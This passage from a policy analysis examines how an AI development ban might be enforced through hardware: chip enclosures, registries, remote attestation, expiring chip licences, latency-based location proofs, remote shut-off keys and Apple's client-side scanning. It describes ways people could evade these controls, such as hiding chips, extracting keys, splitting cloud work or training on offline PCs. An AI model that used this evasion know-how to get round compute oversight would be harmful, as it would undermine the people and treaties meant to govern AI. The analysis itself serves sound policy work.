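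Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips, which would need only minor changes to existing technology. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could still generate text answers to users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. The group could still train models on its own, however. On the draft treaty's assumptions, 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months.

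Enclosures have weaknesses too. Aarne and Petrie expect that, at least initially, inspectors would need to check randomly chosen devices for tampering. They also warn that an owner who defeated the protection on only a few devices could break rules on running or modifying models. The authority also needs access to a chip before it can attach anything to it. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting could take one to two years if governments are already tracking the chips.

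Moving chips into supervised sites, where their owners could still use them remotely, requires less new technology. Under an appendix to the draft treaty, governments would locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take up to two years, although the treaty text allows only 120 days. On the slower timetable, the owner of 99 H100s could secretly complete six prohibited runs of 10²⁴ FLOP before the search ended.

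Supervised chips also remain usable, so a government that abandoned the treaty could seize them and begin training quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to keep existing AI services running. Barnett points out that some states may refuse to open military data centres, or may stockpile chips before a ban begins.

To find the smaller clusters, governments could require owners to register them and check the declarations against several years of sales records. Scher and colleagues list Super Micro among the server makers that would supply those records. If the allegations in the smuggling case are true, people inside a supplier can help corrupt the evidence. Owners who expect registration to lead to confiscation also have a reason not to declare their hardware.

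Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic. They think a census could cover nearly all data-centre chips, because a few multinational companies own most of them and already keep records for export controls. They expect the uncounted chips to be comparable to other marginal sources of computing power, such as consumer chips. That may be enough for their aim of governing the most powerful models, but the draft treaty's fixed ceiling leaves much less room for uncounted chips.

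A government could also buy the chips. At the 2025 price of H100s, 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost roughly $20 billion. Scher and colleagues would also buy broken chips, at a lower price, so that no one could repair them. But smuggled chips may already sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. A ban would make unmonitored chips even more valuable to people determined to train AI, who would be the least likely to sell.

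Confiscation removes the owner's choice, but officials still have to find the hardware. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, so seizing chips in the United States might cost about as much as buying them. A ruler without such limits could pay nothing and search homes at will.

### Australia's gun buyback

Australia's gun buyback gives some idea of how much a government can collect from private owners. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, Australian governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, along with pump-action shotguns. Over roughly a year, they bought about 650,000 guns, about a fifth of the estimated number in the country, for around A$300 million.

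Nobody knows what share of the banned guns this was, because several states had not required owners to register rifles and shotguns. A national amnesty in 2017 brought in about 57,000 more guns, so some had certainly remained in private hands illegally.

Chips might be easier to collect than guns in one respect, because they lose value quickly and many owners would welcome a good price for an old one. But Australia could count a partial collection of guns as a success, because each gun it removed was one fewer that someone could use to kill. A safety coalition might collect most chips and still fail if one group kept enough to train a dangerous model. Unlike a hidden gun, a hidden chip also becomes more capable each year as software improves.

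### Recalling gaming cards

Aarne and Petrie think a recall could work for some data-centre chips but would probably be impractical for gaming cards already in circulation. They conclude that limits on new gaming cards would do little against malicious users, who could simply keep or buy old ones, so the harm to trade and ordinary buyers would outweigh the benefit. They would rather watch for bulk purchases, for example by asking distributors to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers.

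They also argue that someone with a few gaming cards would pose little threat without the weights of a powerful model, which well-protected data centres could keep secret. Open-weight models weaken this argument. The argument about old cards also depends on how long a ban lasts. Restricting new cards would barely change what people own in the first year, but it would matter more over several decades as old cards broke, unless better methods had made the remaining cards powerful enough to pose a threat.

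### Waiting for old hardware to wear out

If 9 per cent of chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 52 per cent (0.91⁷) would remain after seven years. If the compute needed for a given capability also fell by two-thirds each year, each surviving chip would contribute about 2,200 (3⁷) times as much towards that capability. The remaining chips together would then be about 1,100 times as useful for reaching it as the full stock was at the start.

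The assumed rate of 9 per cent is close to what Meta experienced when it trained Llama 3 in 2024. Over 54 days, faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times on a cluster of 16,384 H100s, which is about 9 faults a year for every 100 chips. Some of those chips may have worked again after a restart or repair, so the rate of permanent failure was probably lower.

Lightly used cards should last longer. If failures depended only on hours of use, a gaming card that ran for two hours a day would have a yearly failure rate of about 0.75 per cent, and 95 per cent of such cards would survive seven years. This is probably too optimistic, because fans and other parts also age while the computer is off. The yearly rate of 9 per cent for constant use may also be too low for very old chips, which tend to fail more often.

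For a fixed capability, the table compares how useful the old stock is at the start with how useful it would be after seven years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 9% of chips fail each year | 0.75% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 times | 0.95 times |
| 1.3-fold | 3.2 times | 6 times |
| 3-fold | 1,100 times | 2,100 times |
| 6-fold | 145,000 times | 266,000 times |

A chip's memory doesn't grow, so the real gain could be smaller for a large model.

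If 9 per cent of chips fail each year, the old stock becomes less useful only if better methods cut the compute needed by less than about 9 per cent a year. If better methods cut it threefold each year, two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel out the gain. Waiting therefore works only if the authority also nearly stops research into better methods. Even with no progress, nine-tenths of the chips would take about 24 years to fail, leaving 66,000 of the original 660,000.

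## Remote attestation and locked consumer devices

Inspectors cannot visit every home computer, but remote attestation might make visits unnecessary. It lets a bank or government office check over the internet what software a device has started, even if the owner would rather hide it. Most new phones and PCs already contain the necessary parts, which manufacturers installed to fight viruses, fraud and copying. An authority could use the same parts to enforce a ban on AI.

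### How a device proves what it has started

The proof relies on hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a program's code, and changing the code changes the number. A PC usually records these hashes in a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, set out the process for routers and similar equipment. PCs follow much the same steps:

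1. The chip holds a secret key that never leaves it. The manufacturer usually issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine device.
2. When the owner switches the device on, a small piece of built-in code calculates the hash of the next program before starting it. That program does the same for the one after it, until the operating system is running.
3. The chip combines each hash with the value it already holds: new value = hash(old value, latest hash). Later software can add to this record but cannot remove an earlier entry.
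4. A distant server sends the device a new random number.
5. The chip signs a report containing the final value and the random number. An old report would contain the wrong number, so the device cannot reuse one.
6. The server checks the signature and the certificate, recalculates the final value from the device's log, and compares the hashes in the log with those of approved software.
7. The bank or other service then accepts the device, limits what it can do, or refuses it.

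*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a bank that deals only with systems known to be "in a good state". It does not define a good state, so each service can decide which software to accept.

The attestation process that Fedorkow and colleagues describe covers only start-up. They leave out continuous checks on a running computer, which they consider a much larger problem. A computer with an approved operating system would therefore pass even if its owner later trained a neural network in a spreadsheet.

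PCs are also harder to check than phones. A phone maker knows exactly what software it installed, while PC owners combine parts from many companies. In *Yes for DRM*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, Cyberax (2025) argues that nobody can predict which hashes an arbitrary PC should produce. An authority could make checking easier by allowing fewer kinds of PC.

### Verified boot and app stores

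Attestation alone does not stop any program from running. The device starts whatever the owner has installed, and a service may then refuse the device. Verified boot acts earlier, during start-up. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot*, each stage checks that the next is genuine before handing over control. A phone can also reject older versions of its software, which prevents owners from returning to one with a known flaw.

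Verified boot can still let the owner choose the operating system. According to the Android Open Source Project, a locked phone starts only a properly signed operating system, but an unlocked one shows a warning and then starts even if the system isn't properly signed. Some phones also let the owner add a key, so that they accept systems signed by either the owner or the manufacturer. A government that wanted a lockdown would have to remove both unlocking and owner-added keys.

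An app store has less power, because refusing to list a program removes only one source of it. If the device allows sideloading, the owner can install the program from elsewhere. The store's refusal amounts to a ban only if the operating system blocks programs from all other sources, as it does on iPhones in most countries.

### Palladium and its critics

The dispute over this technology began around 2002. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry group that included Intel, Microsoft and IBM, had published a standard for a security chip two years earlier. Microsoft then announced Palladium, which would combine a similar chip with changes to the processor and a protected area in Windows.

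Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, became the best-known critic of trusted computing. Anderson (2003), in *\`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, warned that it would transfer control of a PC from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. Disney, for example, could restrict a film to PCs that attested they were running an approved player. Owners could turn the system off, but they would lose access to protected files and perhaps to their bank accounts. He thought the consequences of turning it off might be intolerable by 2008.

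He expected censorship to spread gradually. Police would first obtain an order against child abuse images or a sabotage manual. People suing for libel or copyright infringement would then ask for similar orders, and a dictator's secret police could delete everything a dissident had written.

In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, calls trusted computing "treacherous computing" because it makes a computer obey somebody other than its owner. He warns of proposed US laws that would require every computer to support it and keep old computers off the internet. Congress did not pass them, but they are an early example of how a government might deal with hardware that people already own, by blocking it from the internet instead of collecting it.

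David Safford of IBM defended the alliance's chip, though not Palladium or copy protection. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002), he pointed out that the chip did not control which programs ran and had no list of approved software. It kept users' secret keys away from viruses, and owners could disable it. Its designers had not tried to protect it against physical attack by the owner, as copy protection would require. Safford compared the critics' argument to calls to ban encryption because terrorists might use it.

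He was right about the 2002 chip, but manufacturers could change some of the features he relied on. A remote service cannot recognize a genuine chip unless somebody has recorded or certified its key. IBM had not recorded any keys because no customer had asked it to. Fedorkow and colleagues describe a process in which manufacturers can certify a key in every device before selling it, though owners may use their own keys instead.

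Microsoft scaled Palladium back, and PCs did not become the locked machines that Anderson feared. In 2015, Stallman called the TPM a "total failure" as a way to enforce copy protection. By 2022, he thought a newer version of the chip had made his original warning come true.

### Consoles, Windows and Android

Console makers have restricted their devices much more than PC makers have, because they often sell consoles cheaply and earn their profits from games. Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in 2006 and at first let owners install Linux on it. US Air Force researchers linked about 1,700 of the consoles to make a supercomputer. In 2010, Sony removed the Linux option with an update, and owners who declined the update could no longer play online. A government could use updates in the same way to restrict computers already in people's homes.

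Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires a TPM, which has put the hardware for attestation into most new PCs. The online game *Valorant* requires a TPM on Windows 11 as part of its defence against cheating. Owners can still run unsigned programs and generally install another operating system, so the Windows requirement does not lock their PCs.

Android apps can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether a phone runs a Google-approved version of Android. In *Remote Attestation Should Not Be Tolerated*, lumi objects that this lets outsiders police what people run on their own devices. Stallman gives the example of bank apps that will not run on GrapheneOS, a version of Android modified for privacy and security. GrapheneOS supports verified boot with its own key, so a phone can have strong protection against tampering and still fail a check for Google's approval.

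In 2023, Google engineers proposed extending attestation to the web through Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request a signed statement that a visitor was using a genuine browser on a genuine device. They hoped to reduce fake ad views, automated accounts and cheating. To discourage websites from blocking visitors who lacked the statement, they considered randomly withholding it from a small share of eligible visitors. Makers of rival browsers objected that the system would still give a few companies power over who could use the web, and Google withdrew the proposal that November. Their opposition worked against a voluntary standard, but a government could make a similar one compulsory.

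### Android developer verification

Google (2025) announced that from September 2026, all Google-certified Android devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand would accept apps only from developers who had verified their identity and registered the app. The rule would later apply worldwide.

Open-source developers protested that this would end sideloading. In November 2025, Google promised an "advanced flow" for installing unregistered apps and simpler accounts for students and hobbyists, as Jacobs reported in *Android won't kill sideloading after all*. According to Business Standard's *Google kicks off Android developer verification process, shares timeline*, the user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is giving them instructions, restarts the phone and waits a day. They then confirm their identity with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and can allow unregistered apps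 for seven days or indefinitely. They can also install such apps from a connected computer.

The first stage began on 30 September 2026 and was narrower than originally planned, covering seven app stores in the four countries. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, reports that the rule applies to certified devices running Android 7 or later, so it affects many phones that people already owned. Google will extend the rule to other countries from January 2027, starting with the same seven stores and adding every other source of apps over several months, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. Registered apps already account for more than 99 per cent of Android installations. Hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification.

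Google says it found malware more than 90 times as often in sideloaded apps as in apps from its own store, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Android Dev Verification Amid Openness Debate*. That figure supports extra caution about sideloading but doesn't show how much malware identity checks would prevent. Critics also doubt that the exception will last. The campaign Keep Android Open points out that Google delivers the advanced flow through its Play Services software and could remove it without updating Android itself. A petition against the rules had more than 318,500 signatures when Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans* covered it.

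The rules do not forbid apps that run AI models, and a day's wait would hardly discourage someone determined to use one. But a government could order Google to cancel the registrations of developers who published such apps. That might satisfy a ruler who mainly wanted to keep AI from most citizens, though a safety coalition would worry about the people who used the exception.

### Enforcing an AI ban by exclusion

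An authority could combine these tools to enforce a ban on AI. It would approve only operating systems built to block unauthorized AI programs, and require banks, mobile networks and internet providers to turn away any device that could not attest to running an approved system. Birkholz and colleagues already describe networks that give full access only to devices that meet the network's rules.

The authority could also use attestation to permit some AI. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device with a protected environment. The device's owner could run the model but would have difficulty copying or changing its weights. Licensed developers could supply models to home computers this way.

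A computer that needs no outside service can ignore remote attestation. The GNU Project's *You, the Problem TPM2 Solves* quotes Gabriel Sieben, who explains that a PC under attestation can still do almost anything, but services can refuse it access. Someone could use an approved phone for banking and keep an old PC offline for AI, moving models and training data between them on a memory stick. The phone would pass every check, because attestation covers only the device being checked.

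Excluding unapproved devices from the internet would do more to hinder large groups of volunteers training a model together online than to stop people working alone, since every machine in a group project would need a connection. Volunteers could try to route their traffic through approved devices, but the authority could require those devices not to share their connections.

To stop them, the authority would also have to ban the sale of unlocked computers. Every new machine would need verified boot that the owner could not turn off and an operating system that restricted browsers, spreadsheets and programming tools. North Korea has gone furthest in this direction. Such a ban would not cover existing computers.

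### How long device locks have lasted

Game consoles provide useful evidence of how well a device's locks hold up against its owner, because millions of people have had a reason to break them. The table shows how long four consoles lasted before someone publicly broke their protection.

| Console | Time on sale before a major public break | Reach of the break |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox (2001) | Less than a year | Exposed a secret that all consoles of the time shared, though most owners still had to alter the hardware |
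| PlayStation 3 (2006) | About 4 years | Exposed a key that worked on all consoles then in use, unless they installed later updates |
| Nintendo Switch (2017) | About 1 year | Affected every console sold until then, more than 14 million, and no software update could repair them |
| Xbox One (2013) | More than 10 years | No earlier public break let owners run copied games |

The Xbox One shows that a company can build a lock that outlasts the product's main years on sale. But Microsoft, unusually, let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, so hobbyists had less reason to attack the rest of the system. The group that exposed the PlayStation 3's weakness argued that Sony had attracted skilled attackers by removing the option to run Linux. A ban on all independent programming would give far more people a motive to break the locks.

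Phones have had similar failures. In 2019, a researcher published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of iPhones that Apple had sold between 2011 and 2017, which Apple could not fix with an update. But anyone using the flaw needed physical access to the phone and had to repeat the process after each restart.

A flaw in permanent code can unlock a whole product line, while an attack that requires laboratory work on each chip may unlock only one device. In 2010, a researcher extracted secrets from a TPM after months of laboratory work. The number of unlocked devices matters for a ban on AI development. One gaming card performing 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second would need more than 300 years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but 1,000 such cards would need about four months if they could be combined without loss of performance.

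Attestation can fail even if most devices remain locked, because someone who extracts one device's key may be able to sign false reports for others. Researchers extracted such a key from an Intel processor in 2018, and Intel had to issue updates and new keys. In 2025, researchers extracted keys from recent server processors. The companies that check the reports can reject a stolen key, but this may also cut off innocent users. Android's rules let phone makers put the same attestation key in 100,000 phones so that services could not use it to identify an individual owner. If such a key leaked, Google could keep trusting it or reject every phone that shared it. Newer phones can receive replacement keys over the internet.

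A system that excludes compromised devices from online services is easier to repair than a lock on the devices themselves. Nintendo could not fix the flaw in the Switches it had already sold, but it could ban modified ones from its online services. A government could likewise stop accepting attestations from a compromised computer within hours. The owner would lose access to online banking but could still use the computer to train a model.

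Anderson describes another weakness that copy protection engineers called "break once, run everywhere". If one person removed the protection from a song, anyone could play the copy. An AI model also spreads as a file, but a computer needs a suitable program to run it. Locked computers could therefore resist a leaked model better than they resisted leaked songs, provided that no approved program could run it.

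### Who would hold the approval keys

Manufacturers usually hold these keys today. Sony, for example, decides what a PlayStation will run, and Google decides which versions of Android pass its integrity check. According to Fedorkow and colleagues, a network device's manufacturer normally supplies both the device's certificate and the list of approved hashes, though whoever runs the check can use other sources. A government could therefore leave the keys with companies and order them to refuse certain software, or it could run the checks itself.

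An international coalition would find it harder to choose who holds the keys. At a conference in Berlin, Anderson joked that a future US president might have one red button to launch missiles at China and another to turn off all of China's PCs. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept the other's control of its computers. If each government held the keys for its own country, it could secretly approve AI work that it had promised to prevent.

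Whoever holds the keys can block any kind of software, including encrypted messaging, rival browsers and tools for getting around censorship. People would struggle to replace an operating system that enforced those decisions. Governments already use companies' control over phones. In 2024, Apple removed several virtual private network (VPN) apps, which can help people reach blocked websites, from its Russian store after the country's communications regulator ordered it to.

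The keys could also identify people. Fedorkow and colleagues designed their process for network equipment, whose administrators need to know exactly which device is reporting. For personal computers, the alliance's standard let the user choose an intermediary to vouch for a chip without telling the service which chip it was. An authority searching for unauthorized AI developers could forbid this arrangement, so that it learned from every check which device was asking for access.

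## Licensing, tracking and remote shut-off of AI chips

Phone and console makers keep control over the devices they sell. Several proposals would give governments similar power over AI chips, which are far fewer than phones and come from a handful of factories. Ansari rates 20 such controls by how close they are to working. Governments could use some immediately, mostly those that gather information or rely on paperwork. Controls built into the chip, which would have to withstand attacks by its owner, still need years of research.

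### Registers and customer checks

A register would give every AI chip an identity number and record its owner and location from manufacture to disposal. Ansari thinks this needs only ordinary engineering, partly because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. Existing rules require some of this information. Since November 2026, sellers can send AI chips to US-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence, but must report the recipient, product and quantity each month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

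Someone who holds a chip can move it without reporting the move to the register, or put its label on another chip. Tiny manufacturing differences might give each chip a fingerprint that is harder to copy than a label, but researchers have not yet shown that this would be secure and practical.

In customer checks like those banks make, a seller or cloud company finds out who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the computing power for. Cloud companies could also count the hours each customer uses AI chips and issue a warning as the total approaches a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer can evade the count by splitting its work among several cloud companies, and the checks don't cover people who run their own chips.

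The US rule of November 2026 extends customer checks to data centres worldwide. Suppliers need a licence to send AI chips to a data centre that gives a company based or owned in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A customer just below the limit could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling, in under six weeks, so the rule suits a state trying to stay ahead of a rival much better than it suits a safety coalition.

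US officials had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. Now a data centre may need permission for chips it has already installed if it starts serving a restricted customer.

### Proving where a chip is

A chip can prove that it is near a certain place because no signal travels faster than light. As in remote attestation, a trusted server sends the chip a new random number to sign, but here the server also times the reply. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

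maximum distance in km = 300 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A reply after 40 milliseconds would prove much less, because the chip could be 6,000 km away or nearby on a slow connection.

Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could sign the replies. But someone who extracted the chip's key could use it to sign replies from a computer in Singapore while running the chip in Shenzhen. An owner could also disconnect the chip, and the authority would then know only that it had lost track of the chip.

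Nvidia has software that uses network delays and attestation data to estimate which country a chip is in, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. In December 2025, Nvidia presented the software, later named Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service that customers would install themselves. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power, to use the software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). At the time, the software monitored more than 100,000 GPUs, a small part of the world's stock.

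The program runs on the server and only reads data from the chip. It can check cryptographically that Nvidia's two newest generations of chips are genuine, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) mentions no such check for the generation that includes the H100. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how audits would verify location. Whoever controls the server could presumably remove the program and keep using the chip.

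### Licences that expire

A chip could instead stop working unless its owner regularly obtained a new licence. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that places thousands of small security blocks across the chip:

1. Each block generates a random number and asks for a licence.
2. The authority signs a licence containing that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a key built permanently into the chip, and adds to its allowance of computation.
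4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the block disables the part of the chip it controls.

Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of those in an H100. Another proposal would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed. At that speed, 16 H100s would take about 500 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

Nvidia's data-centre chips can already check signed software and attest to their condition. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to activate, which shows that licensing part of a chip can work commercially. But nobody has built a prototype that could enforce an AI ban against an owner with a laboratory. Petrie's blocks would be exposed across the chip's surface. A separate processor in a sealed enclosure, like the one proposed for existing chips, would be easier to protect, but one successful attack would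 defeat the control.

Ansari cites an estimate that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, or at least five and a half years in total. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, by the time licences on data-centre chips were common, one gaming card running for a year could be enough for a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

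### Limits on connections

The connection limits that Scher and Thiergart propose for existing chips could also be built into new ones. One proposal would limit connections outside an approved group to 1 gigabyte per second. At that speed, a full set of corrections for a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, would take 144 seconds to send. Ordinary training, which exchanges corrections after every step, would become extremely slow.

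No chip has such a limit today, though Ansari thinks governments could soon restrict cluster size with equipment outside the chip. Owners might be able to get around a limit without tampering, because newer methods of distributed training avoid most of the traffic it would slow. Nobody has published a speed limit that would stop leading AI developers without harming other large-scale scientific computing.

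### Who could shut a chip off

If a chip needs a licence that expires, the authority can shut it off by refusing to renew. It could also send a command that disables the chip at once, or make the chip stop if it fails a location check. One government or company could hold the only key, but some proposals would divide control among several governments. Ansari calls shared control speculative, since no prototype exists and nobody has settled what happens if one key holder doesn't respond.

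Requiring more signatures does not always make a shut-off harder. The table shows what happens if five governments hold keys.

| Signatures needed to renew a licence | Who can keep a chip running | Who can shut it off by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Five | All five together | Any one |
| Three | Any three | Any three |
| One | Any one | Only all five together |

A treaty that required every member to sign each chip license would prevent secret approvals, but any one government could shut off everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, no government could shut off a rival's chips on its own, but any of them could license its own forbidden work. A majority rule among five members is a compromise that fails if three of them act together.

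### US law in December 2026

No US law yet requires AI chips to carry a tracking device or a shut-off switch. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and periodic inspections could satisfy it. Rehman objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit, so inspectors need to arrive with little or no notice.

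The committee's version does not require location tracking or remote shut-off, and the Commerce Secretary could waive parts of it, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

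Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and verify that licence before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster also says Nvidia told him privately that it could carry out the act's tracking measures, which its industry association had called "potentially infeasible". Doctorow described this kind of escalation in copyright, though so far the bill is only one legislator's plan.

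The January 2026 export rule, which Scott Alexander compared with Plan A, loosened controls on chip sales to China. It allowed the Commerce Department to approve sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal. Sellers had to show that the buyer had security procedures and screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the chips. These conditions resembled Plan A's checks on buyers, but they applied only to exports, created no domestic register, and came with permission to sell more chips, which may explain why they met little opposition.

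The conditions have also barely been tested in practice. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but none had shipped. Nvidia later stopped its H200 sales to China.

### The dispute over backdoors

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reported that China's internet regulator had accused the company of building in kill switches and extensive tracking functions. Nvidia denied this. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also rejected American proposals to add such controls, and listed medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use its GPUs. The company called the controls a "gift to hackers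 and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers, but the security risk is real. If a chip obeys a shut-off command, anyone who steals the key can disable hospitals' scanners along with AI companies' servers. Expiring licences avoid part of this problem, because a thief with the signing key could issue licences but not cancel existing ones. An attacker could still stop chips by knocking out the licensing service until their licences expire.

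Longer licences would reduce that danger but give smugglers more time. If each licence covered 30 days of full use, someone who obtained 1,000 newly licensed H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP before the chips stopped.

### Abuse and its safeguards

Whoever controls remote shut-off can use it against rivals as well as dangerous AI. A government could disable an ally's data centres during a trade dispute, and a ruler could refuse to renew the licence of a company that served the opposition. Ansari regards this concentration of power as the main objection to remote shut-off.

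Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, suggest that several parties approve any enforcement action. They also advise caution with devices that both check compliance and enforce it. The paper describes six largely independent ways to check what large data centres are doing:

- security features inside the chips
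- taps on the connections between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

None of these methods requires a shut-off switch. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, though they depend on people being willing and able to report violations. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until research advances substantially.

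Publishing chip designs would let outsiders look for hidden functions, but they would also need to know that the factory had built the published design. Baker and colleagues say that comparing a scanned chip with its design is an unsolved problem. Limiting what a circuit can do offers further protection. For example, a circuit that can only count operations cannot read a user's messages, as long as no update can change its function.

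These safeguards do little against a ruler who controls all the key holders. A signature shows that someone used a key, but not that they were free to refuse. Five ministries that answer to the same ruler offer no more protection than one key holder, and publishing the design helps little if the ruler imprisons researchers who find a backdoor.

Foreign key holders could limit some abuses by refusing to license the ruler's own chips or by preventing the ruler from disabling chips in other countries. But they could not protect people inside the country, because the ruler could cut off their electricity or seize their computers. The ruler could also order new chips that accepted only domestic keys, if a factory agreed to make them.

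### The same controls on gaming cards and laptops

Current US proposals concentrate on data-centre chips. Representative Brian Mast, who sponsored another chip export bill, said Nvidia could sell as many chips as it liked for "war games on Xbox", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Foster's planned bill could also cover some gaming cards, because someone would have to decide which of them counted as advanced GPUs.

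Chip area would not be a serious obstacle, because a top gaming chip has roughly as many transistors as an H100 and Petrie's security blocks would again take up less than 1 per cent of it. But location checks would reveal much more about people than checks on data-centre chips do, because a laptop travels with its owner. One slow reply would identify at most a broad region, but frequent checks from several nearby servers could show when someone left a city or crossed a border.

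Expiring licences would also make ordinary computers depend on a remote service. If 100 million computers had to renew their licences and 99.9 per cent of renewals succeeded, 100,000 computers would slow down or stop each time. Limits on connections between chips would achieve little, because someone training a model on one gaming card doesn't need to connect it to another.

Requiring a licence for every gaming card would also weaken the safeguards for smaller users. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for thousands of AI chips running for months, partly to leave those users alone. Licensing gaming cards would give the authority power over people who had never trained a model, and would still miss the cards sold before the rule. A safety coalition would have little reason to accept these drawbacks while dangerous training required a data centre.

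## Scanning people's devices for forbidden material

An authority could also search people's files instead of restricting their chips. In client-side scanning, software on the user's own device can check a photo or message before it is encrypted. Apple designed the best-known system in 2021 to find images of child sexual abuse and later abandoned it. An authority enforcing a ban on AI could use similar software to look for forbidden models or for signs that someone was training one.

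### Apple's plan

Apple wanted to compare photos with a list of known abuse images. It used a perceptual hash, a short number that usually stays the same when somebody resizes or crops a picture. A simple perceptual hash shrinks the picture to 64 grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average. In remote attestation, by contrast, any change to a program produces a different hash.

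Apple (2021) described the process in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*:

1. Child safety organizations supply hashes of known abuse images. Apple keeps only those that organizations in at least two separate jurisdictions have submitted.
2. Apple includes the list, in encrypted form, in the operating system that all its users receive.
3. When a user uploads a photo to Apple's iCloud Photos service, the phone compares the photo's hash with the list. The phone never learns whether they match, but sends the encrypted result with the photo.
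4. Once an account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches, Apple can decrypt the matching results and see low-resolution copies of those photos.
5. A person at Apple checks the copies. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child safety organization.

The threshold relies on a method called secret sharing. Each matching result carries one point on a secret curve, and Apple needs enough points to work out the curve and obtain the decryption key. If the curve were a straight line, for example, Apple would need two points, because a line through a single point could have any slope.

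Apple found three false matches in a test on 100 million innocent photos, but to be cautious it assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with 100,000 innocent photos would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false match, but almost no chance of 30. Apple aimed to flag fewer than one innocent account in a trillion.

That calculation covers accidental matches, but someone could also deliberately send a victim 30 harmless-looking pictures whose hashes match those of forbidden images. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that Apple therefore planned to check the decrypted copies with a second, independent hash before anyone looked at them.

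### Why Apple withdrew it

Few people disputed the cryptography. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, which Apple published, Pinkas concluded that the system revealed nothing about photos that did not show child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Bellare, in a separate assessment with the same title, agreed that Apple had found a way to detect offenders while respecting privacy.

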